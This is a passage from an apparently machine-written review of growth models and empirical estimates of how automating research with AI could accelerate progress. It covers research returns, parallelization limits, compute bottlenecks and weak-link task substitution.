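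Almeida and colleagues run a scenario with exactly that value, though they describe it as AI research benefiting from earlier algorithms. Growth in the scenario is explosive from almost any starting point, even though the population shrinks by 1 per cent a year. The β for general research is 3.1 in both models, so the difference comes from the β for AI research, after subtracting what AI contributes to its own development.

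A second calibration uses values mostly from the meta-analyses by Neves and Sequeira, with a λ of 0.1 and a β of 0.2 for general knowledge and 0.14 for AI. Growth is again steady. If AI helped with its own research, the model would again cross the threshold for explosive growth, but only barely.

The model also has no output or capital, so a richer economy can't buy more chips to run more AI workers. Almeida and colleagues suggest adding capital in future work. They set aside AI that could do every job as science fiction. That view was common among economists in January 2024, but it is a poor basis for a forecast now.

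Their other two models support the conclusion less clearly. In one, AI raises λ itself, and growth rises without limit whenever both AI knowledge and the number of researchers are growing. In the other, AI makes existing knowledge more useful to researchers. At the start of their population projection, that model's long-run growth rate of ideas is close to 15 per cent a year, far above anything in the historical record.

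### The models compared

The table gives returns instead of β, with λ at the value each model uses. The last column includes the recalculations above.

| Model | Research returns | Source of the returns | Main result | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues, 2026 | Software 1, chips 5, general 0.32 | Ho and colleagues for software, Bloom and colleagues for the rest | Explosion if AI does 13% of tasks in every sector | Threshold of 46% with a β of 3.1 in all research |
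| The same model, six-year simulation | The same | The same | Infinite output within six years of full software automation, with 5% automation elsewhere | No explosion if the β for software is above about 1.5 |
| *Takeoff speeds report*, 2023 | Hardware 5.2, software 1.25 | Graphics chips from 2006 to 2022, studies of software | About three years from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | Software progress on fixed chips slows if its return is below 1 |
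| *GATE*, 2025 | Hardware 1.8, software 0.44, per unit of spending | Davidson for hardware, Erdil and colleagues for software, both reduced | World growth of about 6 to 60% a year during automation | Less investment if the planner is uncertain about automation |
| Almeida and colleagues, 2024 | General 0.26, AI 2 | Bloom and colleagues for β, with λ set to 0.8 | Steady growth of 1.6% in general knowledge and 5.2% in AI | Explosion if the β for AI is 0.2, or if AI helps with AI research |

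## Estimates from software and AI research

Several of these models depend more on the return to software research than on the economy-wide return, and the two may be very different. Many software estimates are close to 1, the threshold for accelerating progress on a fixed stock of chips, so modest errors in the data can reverse the forecast.

### A chess program with daily records

Erdil and colleagues found their most detailed data in computer chess. Developers of the open-source program Stockfish test changes on a shared platform that records how many tests it completes each day. The researchers used that number to measure research effort, and Stockfish's rating on the Elo scale, which ranks chess players, to measure technology. A stronger version can match an older one with less computing time, so they counted every 99 Elo points as a doubling of efficiency. This gave them 255 measurements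 of efficiency up to 2024.

Efficiency jumped in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network to judge positions. Ordinary random shocks would almost never produce such a jump, so the fitted model also includes rare, large shocks. The best fit has a λ of 0.39, a β of 0.48 and a return of 0.83 (95 per cent range roughly 0.5 to 1.1).

Unlike the productivity data, the chess data contain some evidence that effort matters. If testing had no effect, a model that includes it would fit this much better by chance only about 0.4 per cent of the time. The equivalent figure for American TFP is 13 per cent. Erdil and colleagues also fitted the models with and without testing to the first 80 per cent of the chess data and used them to predict the rest. The later data were about 16 times as probable under the model with testing. The researchers still consider this weaker evidence than they would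 like.

Dividing the growth rate of efficiency (55 per cent a year) by that of testing (23 per cent) would have given a very different return of 2.4. That method assumes steady progress, but the fitted exponents imply that progress should have been slowing towards 19 per cent a year. With those exponents, extra testing raises the growth rate of efficiency by about 9 per cent of its value each year, while the growing difficulty of finding improvements lowers it by about 26 per cent.

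The return of 0.83 is also a return to tests rather than to developers. Each test requires computing power as well as an idea, so a program with ten times as many developers but the same computing power might improve much less than the estimate implies.

### Four fields with one growth rate each

For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress. They measured research effort by the number of people publishing papers in each field. The figures below for growth in the number of authors are the growth in efficiency divided by the simple ratio they report.

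| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Growth in authors (% a year) | Return r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 64 | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 46 | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Logic solvers | 2 years | 8 | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 7 | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

Logic solvers, which look for a way to satisfy many logical conditions at once, have the highest return even though they improved much more slowly than computer vision. Their return is high because the number of authors barely grew.

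Erdil and colleagues also inferred the two-year doubling time for logic solvers rather than measuring it directly. They relied on a study which found that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware, and they assumed that hardware had doubled in efficiency every two years. The return of 3.5 therefore combines that rule of thumb about hardware with a count of authors.

### Papers, staff and computing

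Estimates for AI research have the same problem with inputs. According to Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) puts the return between 1 and 4. A software intelligence explosion is AI progress that keeps accelerating without more chips or human researchers. Eth and Davidson compared how quickly efficiency doubled in several areas with how quickly research inputs grew.

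*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) measures research effort by the number of published papers. It estimates a return of 1.9 for language models, with a 90 per cent range of 1.1 to 3.2, and 1.3 for computer vision, with a range of 0.7 to 2.1. But a count of papers on language misses useful work in other fields. For example, language models use residual connections, a technique inspired by work on computer vision.

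Another measure of research effort used OpenAI's staff and computing. Since late 2022, the company's spending on computing had grown about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. Computing received roughly two thirds of research money, and weighting the two growth rates accordingly gives growth in research effort of about 3.2-fold a year. Meanwhile, the computing needed to train a language model of given quality had fallen each year to about a third of the previous year's level, a threefold gain in efficiency. Dividing the logarithm of this gain by the logarithm of the growth in research effort gives a return of about 0.96.

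For language models, changing the measure of effort halves the estimated return. Neither measure is clearly better. The company figures leave out academics whose ideas OpenAI used. Academic research probably grew more slowly, so including it would raise the estimated return.

Both estimates could also be too high if the number of AI researchers grows but computing for experiments does not. If researchers account for only a third of research effort, increasing their number alone gives about a third of the return. That lowers the estimate for language models from 1.9 to about 0.6, and the one based on OpenAI's inputs to about 0.3. Ho and Whitfill argue that experiments, such as giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets, would be more informative than further fits to existing data.

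### What an extra point of capability is worth

More efficient algorithms do not automatically supply more research effort. They first have to make AI systems more capable, and the more capable systems then have to help researchers. Cunningham and colleagues therefore write the condition for self-sustaining acceleration as a product of three numbers:

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

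Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing it takes to train a model of a given ability. The training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, at predicting text fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. If the product is above 1, an improvement in efficiency eventually leads to a larger one, even if staff and computing stay constant.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. From 2023 to 2025, the number of staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year, and the stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort tripled each year. One of the main published estimates is that algorithmic efficiency also triples each year, which gives a return of 1.

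They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many AI tests on one scale. A tenfold increase in training compute raises a model's score by about 15 points, or 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. They assume that better algorithms raise the score as much as an equal gain in compute. With a return of 1, acceleration requires each extra point to raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

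That threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. The table shows the same calculation for the other estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, with research effort still growing threefold.

| What the estimate covers | Growth in algorithmic efficiency a year | Return r | Required gain per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 42% |
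| Initial training, largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| Initial training (used in the calibration) | 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| All stages of training, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| All stages of training, higher estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

They estimate the actual gain per point by comparing two models from the AI company Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that using AI benefited engineers. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point. Reaching the 15 per cent threshold would have required about a ninefold gain.

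The 9 per cent is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gains, and a survey of technical workers by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Making researchers four times as productive also does not quadruple research effort if they still have to wait for experiments. If researchers account for a third of effort, the gain is about 3 per cent per point.

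An average can also understate recent gains. If the first 8 of those 16 points brought no benefit and the other 8 brought the whole fourfold gain, each of the later points would be worth 19 per cent, enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the gain per point is rising, and do not rule out that it will soon cross the threshold.

Even below the threshold, the feedback could speed up progress considerably. At 9 per cent per point, the three numbers multiply to about 0.56. Each improvement in algorithms then leads to another just over half as large, and the series adds up to about 2.3 times the original.

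### Narrow and broad capabilities

A faster feedback loop in AI research does not necessarily make AI better at most other work. Cunningham and colleagues call a capability narrow if it helps improve AI algorithms, and broad if it raises economic output. Only narrow capabilities feed back into AI research, so algorithmic progress could accelerate without a similar acceleration in the rest of the economy.

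Suppose that each 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the growth rate of efficiency by 0.2 per cent, but also weakens its effect on broad capabilities by 0.3 per cent. Algorithms then improve faster and faster while progress in broad capabilities slows. This could happen if tasks outside software need data that better algorithms cannot replace. A high return measured in AI research would then be a poor guide to returns in medicine or materials science.

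The loop can also stall within AI research if AI speeds up only part of it. For example, training a model might involve two processes that use equal amounts of compute, only one of which AI can improve. Even if that process came to need no compute, training would become only twice as efficient. The return estimated from the early gains would be high, but it could not last.

METR found signs of such a limit when it had agents speed up the training of a small language model. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found cheap improvements at first, but largely stopped making progress after a few thousand dollars of spending. The returns to spending on human researchers declined much more slowly. The evidence covers only one task, and the curve for agents comes from a single run, but it suggests that spending more on AI labour did not yet bring the steady returns that growth models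 assume.

### More tasks or more AI labour

Tadepalli objects to measuring all research with one quantity because doing so implies that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. By that logic, some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

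Neither is enough alone. In Tadepalli's model, if AI can do half of all research tasks, even unlimited AI labour raises research output only about sixfold, because people still have to do the other half. If AI can do 90 per cent of tasks, the limit is about 370-fold. But if the available chips supply only as much labour as the human researchers do, output can at most double, however many tasks AI can do. With fixed staff and chips, progress accelerates only if two returns are both above 1:

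efficiency return = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort

capability return = rate at which the human-only share shrinks / [(1 − σ) × growth of research effort]

Here σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Tadepalli sets at 0.61.

Nobody outside the AI companies has a full list of research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Since 2023 the time horizon has doubled every 131 days. Based on how working time is spread across METR's test tasks, each doubling lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of the growth in time horizons to better software and the rest to more computing, which gives a capability return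 of about 3.5.

That figure is above 1, but it depends on an estimate of how working time is distributed that comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours. Fitting the same curve to tasks longer than one hour lowers the return to about 1.4. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which much research lacks.

Tadepalli finds an efficiency return of only 1.07 by combining four estimates of how fast AI becomes more efficient, which range from about 9 per cent to more than threefold a year. The lowest counts only improvements that work equally well for small and large models. Leaving out that estimate would raise the return to about 1.3, while counting computing for experiments as part of research effort would lower the return to 0.8.

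Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of plausible inputs. Both returns were above 1 in 49 per cent of them, and only the capability return was in another 37 per cent. Tadepalli does not treat the 49 per cent as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, and the data from past AI development are too noisy to support a precise probability. The model also leaves out the computing needed for experiments and some possible benefits of AI with better research judgement than any person. Knowing how fast AI is becoming cheaper to run at a given level of performance would help most, removing 45 per cent of the uncertainty in the simulation.

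### Laboratory figures from 2026

AI companies have begun to publish measurements of how much AI helps with their own research. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, compares AI with human researchers at making decisions about AI research. Cunningham and colleagues report that in April 2026 the model Claude Mythos Preview beat the researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. Recent models generally do better on optimisation problems than people given 8 to 40 hours, but they usually fail at complex debugging.

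These figures are some evidence that AI is contributing more research effort, but not that research has a higher return. They come from comparisons of AI with people on selected decisions and problems, and do not measure how much the work improves the next model. Favaro and Clark also report that the lines of code each engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but more code may not lead to better algorithms.

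Computing figures also suggest a large increase in research input. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for coding had risen 100-fold in six months. A rise from 0.001 to 0.1 per cent would hardly matter, but a rise from 0.5 to 50 per cent would transform research. Cunningham and colleagues left this input's growth out of their calibration because they did not know its share of research spending and thought it was probably still small. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the industry's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If research effort has been growing faster than threefold a year, the same rate of algorithmic progress implies a return below 1.

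Faster progress would not by itself show that the returns to idea production are higher. In August 2025, METR published forecasts of whether the growth of effective computing would triple by 2029. Experts gave this a median chance of 20 per cent, and forecasters with strong track records gave it 8 per cent.

If the speed-up happened, larger training runs could account for some of it. Even if algorithmic efficiency itself began to grow three times as fast, the exponents in the idea production function could have stayed the same if research effort rose enough. The required increase would be threefold with λ at 1, or about 17-fold with the λ of 0.39 from chess.

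To distinguish higher returns to research from an increase in research inputs, researchers would need regular figures for staff, experiments and AI labour, and measurements of algorithmic efficiency over the same months. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on how much AI companies spend running AI for their own research, which is probably the input that has changed most.

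## Where human research history may mislead about machine researchers

Growth models that replace people with machines usually keep the historical exponents and change only the amount of research effort. That amount could soon be far larger than any in the data economists used to estimate the exponents.

### Far outside the observed range

American research effort grew by about 4.3 per cent a year between the 1930s and the 2000s. At that rate it doubles every 16 years and takes about 160 years to rise a thousandfold. The number of AI researchers could grow much faster, since a company can start new copies of a model as soon as it has the chips to run them. The table shows how much the flow of new ideas would rise before technology had time to change.

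| λ | Research effort doubles | Research effort rises 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.1 times | 4 times |
| 0.4 | 1.3 times | 16 times |
| 0.75 | 1.7 times | 178 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 1,000 times |

Setting λ at 0.4 or 0.75 changes the predicted effect of doubling research effort by only about a quarter, but it changes the predicted effect of a thousandfold increase by a factor of 11.

The exponent may also change as effort grows. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, ran up to eight AI agents in parallel on 30 machine-learning competitions and compared the results with those of human entrants. After 24 hours, one agent ranked above 57 per cent of the entrants on average, four agents above 71 per cent and eight above 72 per cent. For a given running time, the formula they fitted makes the odds of beating a human entrant proportional to

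log(4.854·N + 1)

where N is the number of agents. Going from one agent to eight roughly doubles these odds, as a constant exponent of 0.35 would. But with 1,000 agents the formula gives 4.8 times the odds of a single agent, while the constant exponent gives 11.2 times. This doesn't show that λ falls, because the researchers chose the logarithmic form in advance, and the odds of winning a competition are not a flow of ideas. It does show how far apart two curves can end up when they agree over the range that anyone has tested.

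### Trammell's limit on parallel research

Unlike a second loaf of bread, a second copy of the same discovery is worth almost nothing, so doubling a laboratory need not double its discoveries. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that standard growth models overlook this limit. They allow for diminishing returns, but still imply that technology could advance arbitrarily fast with enough researchers.

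His example is a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in the next ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them run many tests at once, but somebody would have to build it first.

AI research has similar limits. Some steps in training a model have to wait for the results of earlier steps, and adding chips doesn't shorten that wait unless the new chips are faster. Researchers also have to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and combine what they find. A company couldn't try every possible model at once, because a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible versions even if each parameter were a single bit.

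Trammell therefore adds an input that he calls parallelization technology, meaning the tools that let people or machines divide, coordinate and combine research. One example is Anthropic's system for running teams of AI agents. The effort that counts is whichever is smaller:

effective research effort = min(R, P)

R is the usual research effort, and P is the amount that existing tools can put to use. Once AI can do all the research, the outcome depends on how fast P improves:

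- If P grows at least as fast as R, the conventional models are right.
- If P grows more slowly than R but faster than the technological frontier, progress still explodes, but more slowly.
- If P grows only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

How fast P has to grow for progress to accelerate depends on how technology is measured. Suppose P is the smaller input and rises in proportion to A^q. The idea production function then gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λq−β), so growth accelerates only if q is above 1/r. With the software return of 1.25 from Davidson's 2023 model, q has to be above 0.8. On a fixed stock of chips, progress then accelerates only if doubling software efficiency raises the number of AI researchers who can usefully work at once by more than 74 per cent.

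Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held back progress more than a shortage of ways to use them, so historical data contain little information about P. The data can still count against an explosion. If AI algorithms have improved more slowly than research effort has grown, progress on fixed inputs will not explode in his model either. If they have improved faster, whether progress will explode remains unknown until someone measures P.

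He proposes an experiment to do that, in which researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making the small language model NanoGPT cheaper to train, and measure progress over a fixed period. They could then see the group size at which extra agents mostly duplicate work, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools. Fixing the period matters because progress also slows when a group has already found the easy improvements, which is an effect of β, not λ.

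### What small teams of AI agents have achieved

Several groups have run experiments close to this one, though with few agents. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents working in parallel beat a single agent on three of four tasks, by 21 per cent on one of them. The extra agents did not improve the result on the fourth task, training a small language model, which is the one most like Trammell's. *AutoScientists* (2026) reports better results on a similar task when agents organised themselves into teams for the model's architecture, its training schedule and its optimiser. The agents found seven improvements of quite different kinds.

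Organisation seems to matter more than communication. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) compares agents that work independently, agents that share experience, and agents that share experience and have specialised roles. It tests them on seven combinations of task and model, most of them measured by how fast the resulting code runs. Code from the agents with specialised roles took 1.9 to 27.5 per cent less time to run than code from independent agents, and 1.3 to 33.9 per cent less than code from agents that only shared experience. These ranges imply that in at least one case, sharing without roles was worse than not sharing.

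Good coordination can also take little computation. In *Stateless Language Agents*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026) use one AI agent to assign experiments to the others. Without assignments, parallel agents repeatedly programmed the same feature. The coordinating agent accounted for less than 0.6 per cent of the text that the models processed. Going from 1 to 15 working agents cut the time taken to use up a fixed budget by a factor of 6.6 to 7.3. If the results were equally good, that corresponds to a λ of about 0.7, well above the 0.39 from computer chess. But the best number of agents varied between tasks, and 15 agents is far fewer than 1,000.

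Working in parallel can be an advantage. When Hambardzumyan and colleagues gave one agent and eight agents the same total computing time, the eight scored 7.5 percentile points higher, probably because a broader search is less likely to get stuck. The advantage depended on the agents sharing a pool of solutions. Eight agents that started every attempt from scratch plateaued at the same level as the single agent.

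### Whether researchers can replace computing power

AI researchers also need computing power for experiments. A fixed stock of chips would hold back progress for a long time if every idea needed a large test run, but not if a larger group of AI researchers could make do with the same number of experiments by designing them better.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution, σ, between compute and researchers. If σ is above 1, adding researchers can keep increasing research effort even when the stock of chips is fixed. If σ is below 1, fixed chips put a ceiling on research effort, however many researchers there are. Progress then accelerates only if φ is above 1, in which case it would accelerate even with a constant number of human researchers. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible.

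One study used 27 annual observations in total from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If firms responded by using much more computing per employee, the two inputs are probably easy to substitute. On this basis, the study estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between them, at 2.58.

Their other version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models. As those models grew, each such experiment became more expensive, even though each calculation became cheaper. The estimate of σ is then −0.10. σ cannot be negative in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

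The data don't show which version is right, mainly because the firms do not publish how much computing they use for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always one third of the computing used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments at the same level for every firm and year, so the second version has no data on how firms respond when experiments become scarcer. It also puts training compute on both sides of the regression, which pushes the estimate of σ towards zero if staff numbers are only weakly related to training compute. The first version is also sensitive to how the price of computing is calculated, and another method lowers its estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line.

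### Weak links

Computing power is one example of a more general problem. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a set of tasks that must all be done. In his model, a 1 per cent improvement in machines initially speeds up progress by 1 per cent multiplied by the machines' share of research spending. If that share is 20 per cent, progress speeds up by 0.2 per cent. The share shrinks as machines improve at the same tasks, because spending shifts to the tasks that are still slow.

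Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply this reasoning to the whole economy and call the slow tasks weak links. (This Jones is Charles Jones, who introduced the idea production function.) Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of spending, and nothing else changes. Output then rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ is now the elasticity of substitution between tasks. They set σ at 0.3, based on studies of capital and labour. They also point out that computers' share of American business income has fallen from about 4.3 to 3.0 per cent since around 2000, despite the enormous increase in computing power, as a σ below 1 would predict.

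| Tasks with infinite productivity | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of spending | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Cognitive work, 33% | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Almost everything, 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

The same formula applies to research done with a fixed stock of chips. If people account for a third of research spending and computing for the rest, unlimited AI labour raises research effort by half when σ is 0.5. The idea production function gives a much larger gain for a thousandfold increase in R, even with λ at 0.2.

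To forecast growth, Jones and Tonetti first estimated how much past growth came from automation. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines performed in each decade, and its answers put the automated share of tasks in American private business at 33 per cent in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. Combined with productivity data, this implies that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. The figure depends heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If automation actually proceeded at half the estimated pace, the gap falls to 0.1 points.

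They then simulated an economy in which better technology leads to more automation, which pays for more research. They set λ to 1 and φ to −2, close to Bloom and colleagues' estimates.

| | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | 9.6% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above trend in 2060 | infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

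These figures come from a preliminary draft of March 2026. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor cites 13 per cent growth by 2040 for the fastest scenario, apparently from a later draft, but expects at least 30 per cent, arguing that automation will come sooner than Jones allows.

The return to research is 1/3 in both columns, so the difference between them comes from how much each new idea improves machines. In the slower scenario, total feedback is 0.95, just below the threshold of 1 for explosive growth. Raising the return to research to Kortum's 0.36 would take total feedback above 1, though the explosion would still take a long time to arrive.

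### Whether automation can outrun the bottlenecks

In the network model of Davidson and colleagues, automating AI research can make growth explosive. They reply that bottlenecks do not overturn this result if machines take over new tasks fast enough, because people can then concentrate on the tasks that remain. When everything else is abundant, halving the share of tasks that need people raises research effort 4-fold at a σ of 0.5 and 2.7-fold at a σ of 0.3.

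If staff numbers grow at the recent rate, Tadepalli's condition for AI research requires the share of work that only people can do to fall by about 28 per cent a year at his σ of 0.61, or by about 45 per cent a year at Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3. Tadepalli's central estimates imply that better software alone has recently cut this share by about 69 per cent a year. In Jones and Tonetti's data, private business automated only 1.7 per cent of its remaining tasks each year.

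The disagreement is therefore largely about whether AI will automate work as fast as it has recently improved on software tests or as fast as the economy has automated work in the past. The last tasks left could be much harder to automate than those in the tests. Charles Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices at lightning speed, but people still decide which matrix to invert.

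*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes a similar pattern among research agents that engineers used in commercial systems for twelve weeks. The agents thoroughly explored the limits of a design, and people then changed it. In one system, more than 150 rounds of agent experiments showed that two goals conflicted under the existing approach, and a person solved the problem by adding a separate processing step. Better agents may learn to make such design changes themselves, so twelve weeks with one generation of models is weak evidence of a permanent limit.

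### Why history may understate machines

Historical estimates of λ come from changes in the number of researchers, or in spending on them. AI can also make each researcher better. Trammell expects AI systems to improve their judgement about which research to pursue much faster than people can. AI systems can also work faster. If every researcher worked ten times as fast and experiments kept pace, ideas would arrive ten times as fast without any extra duplication, whereas ten times as many researchers would produce ideas only 2.5 times as fast if λ is 0.4.

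Copying may raise λ as well. A new human researcher needs years of education and then has to keep up with everyone else's work. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026) presents a model in which people in larger communities spend more of their time absorbing what others have found. This effect alone makes knowledge advance in proportion to the square root of the number of researchers, equivalent to a λ of 0.5. A new copy of an AI model can start with all of an existing copy's knowledge, and copies can share code and experiment records directly. AI may also combine knowledge from many fields, whereas each person can master a shrinking fraction of what humanity knows.

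Trammell accepts that such advantages could produce a large jump in how many researchers can work together. But a single jump, like any one-time rise in θ, leaves r unchanged, so it does not by itself keep growth accelerating. r would rise only if further progress in AI kept making coordination easier.

Copies have a disadvantage too, because they tend to think alike. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers to make AI systems more varied eventually, but for now they vary less than people do. There are signs of this in science. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) cites a study of natural science papers in which researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics narrowed by 4.6 per cent. The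 threefold difference may not all be due to AI, because people who adopt it may have been more productive already.

### The 2026 results in mathematics

Machine research can quickly diverge from the historical pattern of human research. In 2026, for example, AI systems solved several famous open problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades.

A forecast based only on the past pace of human mathematicians would have missed this. But we can't infer λ from the faster pace alone. Suppose the number of major problems solved each year rose 16-fold. That would take about a 1,000-fold rise in effort if λ is 0.4, but only a 40-fold rise if λ is 0.75. Better AI systems could also produce the same increase without any rise in their number. We can't separate these explanations by counting solved problems unless we also measure how much AI labour went into them. The count also doesn't show whether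 the pace will last, since AI may have solved the easier problems first.

Mathematics lacks most of the obstacles that slow other research. A proof needs no laboratory or large training run, and many problems can be attacked independently. Most importantly, proofs can be checked. If each attempt at a problem has a one in a thousand chance of success, a thousand independent attempts have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one correct proof, and a reliable checker will find it. Without a checker, researchers would have to pick out the correct proof from hundreds of wrong ones, and making more attempts would not make this easier.

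Hambardzumyan and colleagues point out that AI agents in mathematics and programming benefit from quick, verifiable feedback. In their competitions, lucky results and programming errors misled the search when agents scored their own work, and the average rank stayed at about 57 per cent between 24 and 72 hours. When a separate system scored every solution on the same hidden data, the average rank rose from 72 to 76 per cent over the same period. Even these problems had a numerical score that a computer could calculate within hours. In medicine, researchers may have to follow patients for years to learn whether a treatment works, and having a thousand times as many AI researchers would not shorten that wait.
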